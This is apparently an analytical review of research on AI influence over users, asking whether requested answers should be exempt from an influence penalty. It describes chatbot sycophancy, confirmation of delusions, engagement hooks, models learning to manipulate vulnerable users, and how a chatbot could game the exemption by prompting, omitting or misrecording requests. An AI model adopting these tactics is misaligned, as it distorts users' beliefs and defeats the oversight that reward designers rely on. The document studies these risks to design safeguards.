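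## What studies show about influence that users asked for

These limits would matter less if answers people had asked for rarely harmed them. Several large studies describe how AI systems respond to people who want advice or a judgment, and others measure the effects of AI arguments on people who didn't ask for them, but very few compare the two situations.

### Harmful answers that users wanted

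The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would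 fail only on conversations the human rated severe.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

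Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Rates were also higher when users showed signs of distress or crisis, which is when consent is least secure.

In most of these exchanges, users got what they had asked for. People seeking a moral verdict almost always asked for one outright, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. People who delegated their actions to Claude asked for messages they could send to a partner or relative. People whose beliefs were at risk of distortion mostly wanted confirmation of something they already suspected, and Claude usually distorted reality by agreeing with them rather than by making things up. Anthropic concluded that people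 were voluntarily giving up their own judgment and that Claude was going along with it.

This doesn't show that asking makes influence more dangerous. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a response to a request, so most harmful replies would be requested ones even if requests made harm less likely. Suppose users request 95% of what a chatbot tells them, and the other 5% is twice as likely to do harm. The requested part would still account for about 90% of the harm. The researchers didn't rate unrequested remarks separately, so we can't tell from their results whether requested influence is safer.

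The study is evidence against the simpler idea that a request makes an answer safe. In a hypothetical case, a user believes with probability 0.70 that their coworkers are secretly watching them, though the evidence they describe supports only 0.10. They ask a chatbot, "Am I crazy?" If the chatbot confirms the suspicion, the belief rises to 0.90. If it explains why coincidence is more likely, the belief falls to 0.40. With a penalty weight of 3, the penalty is 0.60 for the confirmation and 0.90 for the honest answer, so an influence penalty with no exemption would favor the confirmation.

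Exempting the belief the user asked about would remove both penalties, so the choice between the two replies would depend only on the ordinary reward. A better rule would exempt only movement toward what the evidence supports, like the cap on belief in the heat pump's savings, and would therefore penalize only the confirmation. But the designer would struggle to set the right figure, because the chatbot has heard only one side of the story and some coworkers do spy on people.

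### How users rated these conversations

The ordinary reward may not favor the honest reply either. Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and companies can train on ratings like these. Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs up more often than average.

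Approval fell below average when conversations contained signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own. This is only limited reassurance, because the classifiers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who writes that they should have trusted their intuition is unlikely to press the thumbs-up button. Approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them, most of whom still held those beliefs.

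*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), whose debriefing was discussed under consent, found a similar pattern in an experiment. The researchers assigned people to talk with an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI. Because the researchers chose which side the AI took, the difference can't be explained by the kind of person who seeks out conspiracy theories. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and that instruction can apply whether or not the user asked to be influenced.

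The Claude ratings also have weaknesses. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and a frightened user might have valued the chatbot's sympathy more than its false claims. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more honest reply. People who bother to rate a conversation probably had an unusually good or bad one.

Companies often train on the scores of a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and choosing among them by the preference model's scores barely changed the share that were disempowering. Training on those scores therefore wouldn't have encouraged disempowering replies much, but an exemption that removed the penalty would have left little to discourage them.

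### Potential harm and actual harm

All the severe rates describe the potential for harm. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no actual value judgment distortion in that sample. These figures are probably too low, because someone who sends a message Claude drafted and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude.

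The study also lacks the kind of baseline an influence penalty needs. A user who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who would also have known only one side and might have agreed just as readily. The data come from one company's chatbot, mostly from models that are now a year old. The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they couldn't follow what a user did next.

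Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is more recent and covers only people who wanted advice. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the researchers kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Questions seeking only facts or general opinions didn't count, so the study would exclude the heat-pump question about running costs but include "Should I buy one?"

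Another automatic classifier flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in 9% of the conversations seeking guidance. The rate was higher on two subjects where answers are hard to check, at 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

The study's finding about disagreement may weaken the argument that users protect themselves by directing the inquiry. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Objecting may have made the answers worse, but this is only a correlation, and people probably push back more when the subject is personal. Still, a user who objects and gets a more agreeable answer could easily believe, wrongly, that they had corrected the chatbot.

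Anthropic used these patterns to build training exercises for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The researchers couldn't isolate how much of the improvement came from the exercises, but the result suggests that a company can reduce one kind of harm from requested answers without measuring influence. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or who people would have asked instead.

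### Covert and open persuasion

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a field experiment with 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

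The experiment can't show what difference it makes when people ask to be influenced. The researchers randomly assigned people to the open conversation, so nobody got it by asking for it. In the covert group, the policy came up in the ordinary course of conversation. Some of those people may have asked about it, but asking about a policy is not asking for hidden arguments against one's own view. The groups differed in whether the persuasion was open or covert, and also in whether it came in a conversation devoted to one policy or in remarks scattered over two months.

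Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through open persuasion. This is a good point about people who would rather talk about something else, but it is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot to argue with them, and a request exemption would remove the penalty in their conversations. They might be easier to persuade than the average participant because they are curious, or harder because they enjoy an argument.

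A penalty on belief change would be 21 times larger for the open conversation, although most people would probably find the covert one more objectionable. A shift of 1 point also matters when a chatbot has many users, because among 10 million people it would mean about 100,000 more giving the answer the chatbot argued for.

Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them doesn't seem to weaken its influence much. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. When participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.1 points, with no detectable difference from the standard version. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A warning may help only if it teaches people something, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention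 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with a brief lesson about AI.

Studies have produced different results on whether AI changes people's opinions in ordinary conversations, when it has no instructions to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's political opinions when told to argue for a side. Informative conversations had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set in advance for what would matter. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that opinions shifted in spoken conversations even without instructions to persuade. If the first result held generally, plain answers to political questions would incur little penalty for changing political opinions, and the exemption would matter mainly for changes in factual beliefs.

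### Whether the effect lasts

The effects of persuasion fade, but not completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had models argue for assigned positions on British political issues. A month after people's conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

A designer therefore has to decide when to measure influence. If 40% of the belief change survived for a month, measuring it then would be like cutting the penalty to 40% of its size. That would make the installer's pitch worthwhile, but still not the honest answer about heat pumps. The two effects might fade at different rates, because people may remember a fact they wanted to know for longer than an argument they never asked to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

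### What people think of being approached

People can object to influence even when it works on them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to name an issue and imagine that a political campaign had contacted them about it. The researchers varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it was meant to change the person's mind. In the persuasive versions, the campaign disagreed with the person and adapted its arguments to what they said. People judged the outreach more harshly when it was meant to persuade, and also when an AI carried it out.

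In every version the campaign started the conversation, so the survey doesn't show whether people would mind less if they had approached the chatbot themselves. It does suggest that an exemption would cover something people dislike if it treated a campaign's message as part of a conversation the user had started. But the 21-point shift from one open conversation suggests that disapproval is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

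### Experiments on advice people asked for

Research on advice between people is closer to the question. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021) summarizes a study in which employees trusted advice much more when they had asked for it. They assumed that colleagues who answered a request meant well, and they distrusted unrequested advice, even from a friend. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, based on remembered conversations and imagined scenarios, found that people considered unrequested advice less useful and were less likely to follow it. It also treated wanting advice as separate from asking for it, and found that people who wanted advice responded to it more favorably.

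If the same holds for chatbots, asking for an answer makes it more influential, whether or not it is any good. Trusting a colleague who answers a question is usually sensible, because the colleague didn't choose the moment or the subject. A chatbot with a hidden aim, like those in the experiments on recommendations, would benefit from the same trust even though that trust would be misplaced.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports the closest experiment with AI. In the first study, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could press a button for advice written by GPT-4. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive such advice or work alone. People in the first study were more likely to request advice when they had little confidence in themselves and a lot in the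 AI. People who ask may therefore already be more inclined to accept the advice, which makes it hard to separate the effect of asking from existing differences between those who ask and those who don't.

In the second study, people who received advice wrote fuller plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% for people working alone. But the researchers had removed a few important steps from the advice, and people who received it came up with 17.9% of those steps, compared with 24.7% for people working alone. In the first study, people who had chosen to get advice also failed to check it thoroughly, so asking for it evidently didn't make them careful enough to notice what it left out.

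Colombatto and colleagues also compared the two studies. When people could choose whether to receive advice, those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves than those who received it, but the reverse was true when the researchers chose. This is some evidence that the same kind of advice affects people differently depending on whether they asked for it. But the studies took place months apart, the second used different wording and less complete advice, and the comparison concerned confidence rather than beliefs.

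In another experiment, *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave a random half of the groups up to five minutes to ask an AI assistant their own questions about inflation and their finances. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A penalty that counted only changes in that understanding would have missed most of the AI's influence. Because the researchers decided who would talk to the AI, the experiment measures the effect of having access to an adviser and can't show what difference asking makes.

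### A comparison that would test the exemption

To test the exemption directly, researchers would have to give the same answers to similar people and vary only whether they had asked. They could give everyone a long list of questions, have each person mark the ones they would like answered, and pick one of those at random. One group would ask a chatbot that question. A second group would get the same answer unprompted, during a conversation about something else. A third would never get the answer. Repeating this with questions people hadn't marked would separate the effect of asking from the effect of wanting to know.

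Half the answers should be honest and half should come from a chatbot with a hidden aim, with a correction afterwards. The researchers would then measure how far people's beliefs had moved, and how accurate those beliefs were immediately and a month later. The exemption would look much better if people who had asked accepted the honest answers more readily and were also more likely to see through the others. If asking only made both kinds of answer more convincing, a request would be a reason to check the answer more carefully, and it would be a mistake for a designer to switch off the penalty because of it.

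No one seems to have published a study comparing AI influence that users asked for with influence they didn't ask for. The Reddit experiment had no comparison group because every poster had invited disagreement. A test with one question per person would also miss effects that build up over a conversation. In most of the Claude conversations that risked distorting someone's view of reality, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, because users took each confirmation as the starting point for their next question.

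## How a system can bring about the requests that excuse it

In those conversations, Claude's replies helped produce the next question. A request exemption would give a system an incentive to do this, because each new question would let it change another belief without penalty. The question would then be a prompted request, one that the system's earlier conduct made more likely.

### What a request is worth

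Suppose a chatbot gets 1 unit of reward if a user's agreement with replacing the boiler this year rises by 0.40, perhaps because an installer is paying for the persuasion. With a penalty weight of 3, that change incurs a penalty of 1.20, so persuading a user who hasn't asked yields a net reward of −0.20, and the chatbot does better by saying nothing. If the user asks whether to replace the boiler, the exemption removes the penalty and the same persuasion yields a net reward of 1.

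The chatbot can prompt users to ask that question by offering to answer it: "Want to know whether to replace it this year?" Suppose 60% of users say yes, while only 6% would have raised the subject themselves.

| What the chatbot does | Share of users who ask | Net score when it persuades | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades users who haven't asked | None | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Waits for the question | 6% | 1 | 0.06 |
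| Makes the offer first | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

The chatbot's expected score is ten times as high if it makes the offer as it would be if it waited. If everyone who would have asked anyway also says yes to the offer, 54 of every 60 requests would not have been made without it.

The percentages are only illustrative, but making the offer would score better than waiting under a wide range of them, since it only has to raise the share of users who ask above 6%. The offer might also shift the user's beliefs, because it implies that replacing the boiler is worth considering. If it moved them by a total of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.15 and the expected score would still be 0.45. Refusals might also lose the chatbot goodwill, but each would have to lower the score by more than 1.35 before waiting became the better choice.

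Narrowing the exemption doesn't help much, because the offer is about the belief that the chatbot gains by changing. The clause that exempts only the belief asked about would cover the whole 0.40, as would the clause that also exempts what follows from the answer. Keeping a third of the penalty would cut the expected score to 0.36, but the score for waiting would then be only 0.036. A cap based on the evidence, or a reference answer as the baseline, would work better when the case for a new heat pump is weak, because the chatbot would be penalized for overstating it. Neither would remove the gain when a fair answer would persuade the user anyway.

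Without an exemption, the persuasion nets −0.2 whether or not the user asks, so this chatbot gains nothing from being asked. The exemption creates the incentive here, although companies can have other reasons to want more questions, such as selling ads.

### A test for the incentive

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it has a reason to influence that variable as a way to raise its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines this formally and gives a test that needs only a diagram. The points in the diagram stand for the system's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and the arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if the arrows lead from a decision through that variable to a reward.

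In their example of a recommender, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect clicks and so reward. The diagram therefore allows an incentive to influence opinions. For the heat-pump chatbot, the exemption adds this path:

opening message → user's request → waived penalty → reward

The definition itself compares two expected rewards. A system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

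E[U given X_d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the system can observe when it decides. U is the total reward, and X_d is the value X would have if the system made decision d. On the left side, d affects the reward only through X, and everything else happens as it would under the optimal policy.

In the example, X is whether the user asks. The best policy is to make the offer and persuade everyone who accepts, so the right side is 0.6. If d is silence, users ask only as often as they would have without the offer, so the left side is 0.06. The two sides differ, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the user's request.

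The diagram alone would not have shown how large that difference is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't compare the strength of incentives and that it requires knowing what causes what. The same path would appear in the diagram if the offer raised the share of users who ask from 6% to 6.1%. So the test gives designers a reason to look for prompted requests in any system with an exemption, but they can't use it to predict how common those requests will be.

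### Ways to produce a request

An offer like the one in the example is the simplest way to bring about a request, because the user can accept it with one word. It can also change the subject. Someone who asked about running costs and then says "yes" to the offer has now asked for advice on a purchase. The offer can be sincere, as in Wei Dai's example, where the AI wants to help.

A chatbot can also leave something out so that the user has to ask for it. The narrower clauses would reward this even in a chatbot with nothing to sell. Under the clause that exempts what follows from the answer, the unrequested warning about small radiators lowered the score from 0.85 to −2.45. The chatbot could instead write, "It also depends on your radiators," and stop there. A user who replies "What about my radiators?" has requested the warning, so the penalty no longer applies. If 60% of users ask, the other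 40% may order a heat pump without getting the warning.

A system that suggests questions controls which requests are easy to make. Under its answer on running costs, the chatbot might list "Which grants can I get?", "How soon could I have one installed?" and "Which models are quietest?" These are sensible questions and the user chooses freely among them, but none is about the drawbacks of a heat pump, and a user who taps one instead of typing may never think to ask about them. The valet in Armstrong's example had the same kind of power when he chose which photos to put on top.

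Clarifying questions can bring about such requests less visibly. If a user writes "What should I do about my heating?", the chatbot might reply, "Would you like to replace the boiler now or wait until spring?" Either answer accepts that the boiler should be replaced. A neutral question would ask whether the user cares most about cost, comfort or emissions. If the system had to clear up an ambiguity, it could defend asking either question.

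There is some evidence that a chatbot can learn when to ask such questions. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service chatbot to extract useful information from customers, such as what they knew about market inventories. A small model decided at each turn whether to ask. It earned reward when a simulated customer gave the information and lost reward when the customer refused. It also earned reward for holding back after a refusal, but was penalized heavily for repeatedly not asking. With GPT-4o mini writing the messages, the trained chatbot got the information from 87% of simulated customers in an average of 1.9 turns. An untrained chatbot told to be proactive succeeded with 86% but took 3.1 turns, so training mainly improved the timing. The study rewarded getting information, not requests, and only six real people took part.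 Still, a designer who rewarded requests in the same way would probably get a chatbot that learned when to ask questions that prompt them.

Some methods don't require the user to do anything new. Suppose 100 users complain that their gas bill has doubled, and 20 of them want advice on replacing the boiler. If the system treats all 100 complaints as requests for that advice, it can earn up to 100 units instead of 20. It has then influenced the record of a request without influencing the user. This is a serious risk if the model that gains from the exemption also decides when it applies.

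The slowest method is to change what the user wonders about. A chatbot might mention heating costs in passing all winter, in answers about budgeting, insulation and holiday plans. Suppose this raises the chance that the user eventually asks about replacing the boiler from 6% to 12%. The expected gain rises by 0.06, but if the remarks together shift the user's beliefs by 0.01, they incur a penalty of only 0.03. No single message looks like an offer, and by the time the user asks, they may think the question was entirely their own idea.

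### Prompting without intent

A system can bring about these requests without planning to manipulate anyone. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, count influence as intentional when a system has an incentive to control something and does influence it. They add that a system without that incentive can still affect the same thing systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

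All six methods can arise as side effects. A model that learned from human conversations may end its replies with offers because helpful people often do. An instruction to be brief can lead the model to omit details that the user then has to ask for. A separate program may fill the menu with whatever earlier users clicked, and a clarifying question may favor one answer because it is carelessly worded. A classifier can mistake a complaint for a request. Almost any conversation, including an honest one about heat pumps, changes what someone wonders about.

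The exemption could turn this accidental prompting into a regular behavior. If replies that end in an offer earn more reward on average, reinforcement learning will make them more common, whether or not the model represents getting a request as a goal. For this to happen, training must credit the offer with what happens on the next turn, so scoring each reply separately would weaken the effect. But a company that tested two versions of its chatbot and kept the one with the higher total score would still favor the version that prompted more requests, even if neither had learned to do so from reward.

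This also limits how much an inspector could learn by asking what the system is trying to do, since a chatbot could bring about many requests without aiming to.

### Sponsored questions

Companies already sell the chance to suggest a question. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, shows related questions below its answers, and in 2024 it planned to let brands sponsor some of them. Someone researching handbags, for example, might see a question about why Chanel has enduring appeal. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, said in S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024) that 40% of questions had a follow-up. He stressed that the answer to a sponsored question would be the same as if the user had thought of it.

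The 40% figure shows there were many follow-ups to compete for, but not how many came from suggestions or what people would have asked otherwise. Keeping the advertiser out of the answer is a real safeguard, but the advertiser still has influence. The Chanel question assumes that the appeal is enduring, so even an impartial answer will consist largely of reasons to admire Chanel. A request exemption would treat the user as having asked for those reasons.

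Perplexity began showing the ads in the US in November 2024. Goodwin, in *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*, reported that Perplexity labeled the questions "sponsored" and wrote the answers itself, and that the first partners included Indeed and Whole Foods. In an example from AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity's Nascent But Growing Ads Business*, a user who searched for the best ice cream saw a sponsored question about whether Whole Foods Market carries freshly made desserts, cookies and sweets. That question is fairly close to the original search, but few people would have asked it unprompted.

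Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, was also interested in putting sponsored questions into its shopping service. He told Del Rey (2024), in *Perplexity's CEO says his AI search engine is becoming a shopping assistant*, that this could be a way to "generate demand and fulfill it right there". If the questions did generate demand, many of the resulting requests would be prompted.

Perplexity has since withdrawn the ads. It stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to the market research firm EMARKETER, and began phasing out existing ads at the end of that year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). Goodwin's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had no plans to bring them back but might reconsider. Executives said that users who saw ads might start to doubt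 the answers. This differs from the worry about prompted requests, since a user could trust every answer and still have an advertiser choosing their questions.

By contrast, Amazon's *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that its sponsored prompts, in testing since November 2025, would become generally available in the US on March 25, 2026. The prompts are short questions or suggestions that appear in search results and on product pages. Clicking one may open a conversation with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, or produce an answer on the page. Amazon enrolls existing ad campaigns automatically. The announcement promotes the prompts as giving shoppers relevant details "before shoppers even need to ask questions".

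How the two companies charged for these ads affects their incentives. According to AdExchanger, Perplexity charged for showing a sponsored question, whether or not anyone clicked it. Amazon charges per click, so it earns money when a shopper accepts the suggestion, which is close to being paid for each prompted request.

So far the prompts don't seem to attract many clicks. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI* describes one midsized seller whose sponsored prompts drew 88 clicks, compared with 500,000 for all its Amazon ads. Each prompt named a brand, so it mostly reached shoppers who had already made a choice. This is only one seller, and the number of people who saw the prompts isn't given, but it suggests the 60% acceptance rate in the heat-pump example is far too high for advertising. A helpful-sounding offer in the middle of a conversation might be accepted much more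 often.

A company can also benefit from longer conversations when it doesn't sponsor the questions themselves. In *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, Rijo (2026) reported that Google was placing ads under its answers to follow-up questions. In one conversation on November 6, sponsored listings for phones and phone cases followed two turns. Each additional question gives Google another place for an ad, so it has a commercial reason to encourage questions even if it has no interest in what the user believes.

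### A benchmark for engagement hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published tests relevant to prompting. The benchmark checks whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment or prolonged use. One of its nine rules forbids engagement hooks, tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for".

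The instructions for the AI judge list eight kinds of hook. These include cliffhangers, such as withholding information the chatbot could have given at once, and open loops, such as promising to discuss something next time. The list also covers making users feel guilty for being away, promising to always be available, and signing off affectionately after a purely factual question. The hint about radiators would probably count as a cliffhanger. The offer to say whether to replace the boiler is a less clear case, because the list has no entry for ordinary offers and a judge could reasonably see this one as useful.

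The same behavior is not a violation if the user explicitly asked for a chatty friend, a companion or an always-available persona. This exception is sensible for adults who know what they want, but it is a request exemption and has the same weakness. A companion app could ask, "Would you like me to always be here for you?" and treat a yes as permission for everything on the list.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from real ones. Each message came with one or more of nine rules to check, for a total of 3,147 checks. Across all nine rules, violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7 to 67.3% for Grok-3, a model 19 months older. GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.6%. The researchers had selected messages that made at least one model break a rule, so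 these rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary conversations.

Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate for hooks in particular, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model. Claude Opus 4.6 used hooks in 36.3% of the relevant checks, and in 34.1% when it had a large reasoning budget. The gap between models suggests that developers can reduce hooks, while the small change in Claude's rate suggests that more reasoning does little by itself.

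Hooks are hard to judge consistently, however. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked, while GPT-5.4 flagged them in 79.3% of the same replies. Human annotators were more consistent, with pairs agreeing on 95% of a sample of 20 replies. Claude agreed with the annotators 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, so the 49.3% figure is probably closer to what people would say. Small changes to the user's wording reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other rule. A designer who withdrew the exemption whenever a judge found a hook would therefore penalize some replies more or less at random.

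Hooks may become more prominent as a conversation goes on. The researchers also looked for real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply was clean but a later one broke a rule. Of the 273 violations they confirmed, 126 were hooks, by far the largest group. These conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, and the researchers had filtered them for violations.

The benchmark can't measure how well hooks work. When the researchers tested newer models on the longer conversations, they kept the user's original messages and ChatGPT's original replies, and asked each model only for the next reply. Each model was answering questions it had played no part in producing. To measure prompted requests, a benchmark would have to let the model's replies affect what the user asks next.

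### Whether suggestions change what people ask

No published study seems to have measured how suggested questions change the questions people go on to ask. A company could find out fairly easily by hiding the suggestions from a random group of users and comparing what they typed with what everyone else typed. The caffeine experiment makes an effect plausible, but the researchers in it told people what to search for, which is a stronger influence than a suggestion.

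The closest work is on helping people discover what they want. In *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and dislikes the formal draft. The assistant asks what tone they would prefer, but the user doesn't know. After seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they realize they want something restrained but still revealing, which they couldn't have asked for at the start.

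Kim and colleagues turned this into a training method with simulated users. Each user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague, such as a poem with an animal in it, to specific, such as a poem about a tabby cat indoors. At first the user knows only a few of the vague wishes. The assistant can reveal a more specific one by asking about it directly or by producing something that satisfies it, and only then can the user request it. The assistant earns 1 unit of reward for each wish it reveals and loses up to 1 unit if its reply is too long.

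This system earns reward for making new requests possible, and applying the test from *Agent Incentives* would reveal a path from its replies through the user's wishes to its reward. Kim and colleagues wanted that path, because in their simulation every wish already belongs to the user. They acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they want. Their simulation can't represent an assistant that talks someone into a wish they were never disposed to have, so it can't show whether the training encourages this.

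The experiments also suggest that offering concrete options can bring out more requests than asking open questions. When the researchers told two untrained models to help users discover their wishes, one mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. On a drawing task, the share of wishes it uncovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The other model offered concrete options, and its share on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. A system that gains from requests may therefore get more of them by offering options than by asking, "What else would you like to know?"

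### When suggestions help

The same results make a good case for suggestions. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, the models trained by Kim and colleagues satisfied users more and took less of their time than the comparison models did. Some participants felt that the assistant had anticipated what they wanted. But essay writing is a matter of taste, and satisfaction is a weaker sign of success when the user could end up with a false belief or an expensive purchase.

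Suggestions can help with factual questions too. Most people who ask about the running costs of a heat pump have never bought one, and many won't know that radiator size matters. If the chatbot suggests "Are my radiators big enough?", the user can find out before spending any money. A list of possible questions might also have helped people browsing without a fixed aim in the live-events experiment, by showing them what was available. A ban on all prompting would hurt these users, especially those who know least about the subject.

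A user can also be glad to have made a request that the system prompted. If 54 of every 60 people who accepted the offer about the boiler would never have raised the subject, some of those 54 presumably had an old boiler and hadn't realized that replacing it could save them money, which a good heating engineer would have pointed out.

The chatbot in the example earns the same reward whether or not the user should replace the boiler. Suppose it can suggest only one question, and 60% of users would accept either "Should I replace my boiler this year?" or "Are my radiators big enough?" The first has an expected score of 0.6. The second earns less because it will often make users less keen on a heat pump. If it earns 0.1 units on average when accepted, its expected score is 0.06. The chatbot will therefore suggest the first question, even to users whose radiators are too small.

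## Keeping prompted requests from counting

The chatbot in this example suggests the question that earns it the most reward because the exemption treats all requests alike. A designer could exempt only requests that the chatbot didn't bring about, or train the chatbot so that it gains nothing by bringing them about. Most methods for doing this come from research on other problems, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards, so they need some adapting.

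### Counting only what the user would have asked anyway

A counterfactual request is what the user would have asked had the system followed the baseline. A designer can use it to scale the exemption:

score = R − λ × (1 − q) × Σ|Δᵢ|

Here q is the probability that the user would have asked anyway. The penalty applies in full when q is 0 and disappears when q is 1.

In the boiler example, 60% of users accept the offer and 6% would have asked unprompted, so q is 10% if all of that 6% also accept. The penalty for the persuasion then falls from 1.20 to 1.08. Each accepted offer scores 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, and the expected score for prompting is 0.6 × −0.08 = −0.048. Waiting still scores 0.06, which is now higher than the score for prompting.

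A company could measure both percentages by withholding the offer from a random group of users. It still wouldn't know how many of the people who would have asked unprompted also accept the offer, because the offer might deter some of them. So q is at most 10% on average and could be zero. This uncertainty matters little because a lower q makes prompting even less attractive.

Overestimating q is more dangerous. Prompting beats waiting again once the designer sets q above 25%, which they would do if they thought more than 15% of users would have asked unprompted. An estimate that is too high for only some users can also cause problems. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and target those vulnerable to manipulation, even when they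 made up only 2% of users, while behaving appropriately with the rest. A chatbot might learn which users the designer is wrong about and make its offers to them.

Estimates for individual users would probably have to come from user simulators, which are models trained to respond as a particular person would. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes how to make simulators more human-like by rewarding replies that a judge model can't distinguish from the real user's. It warns that a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Simulators that haven't been calibrated against real people often agree too readily, according to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), and a system in training can exploit this. A simulated user who showed interest in everything would make q too high. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual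 User Engagement Simulation* (2026) calls its simulator a useful stand-in for training but "not an oracle".

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) give the closest formal model in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a system whose user keeps correcting its reward function, which gives the system a reason to manipulate the corrections. They propose having the system maximize the reward function the user would have arrived at if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy. The system then has no reason to influence the real corrections, except to make them more informative about the hypothetical ones. This approach assumes that people's corrections follow stable patterns that the system can learn. Another drawback is that the system may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

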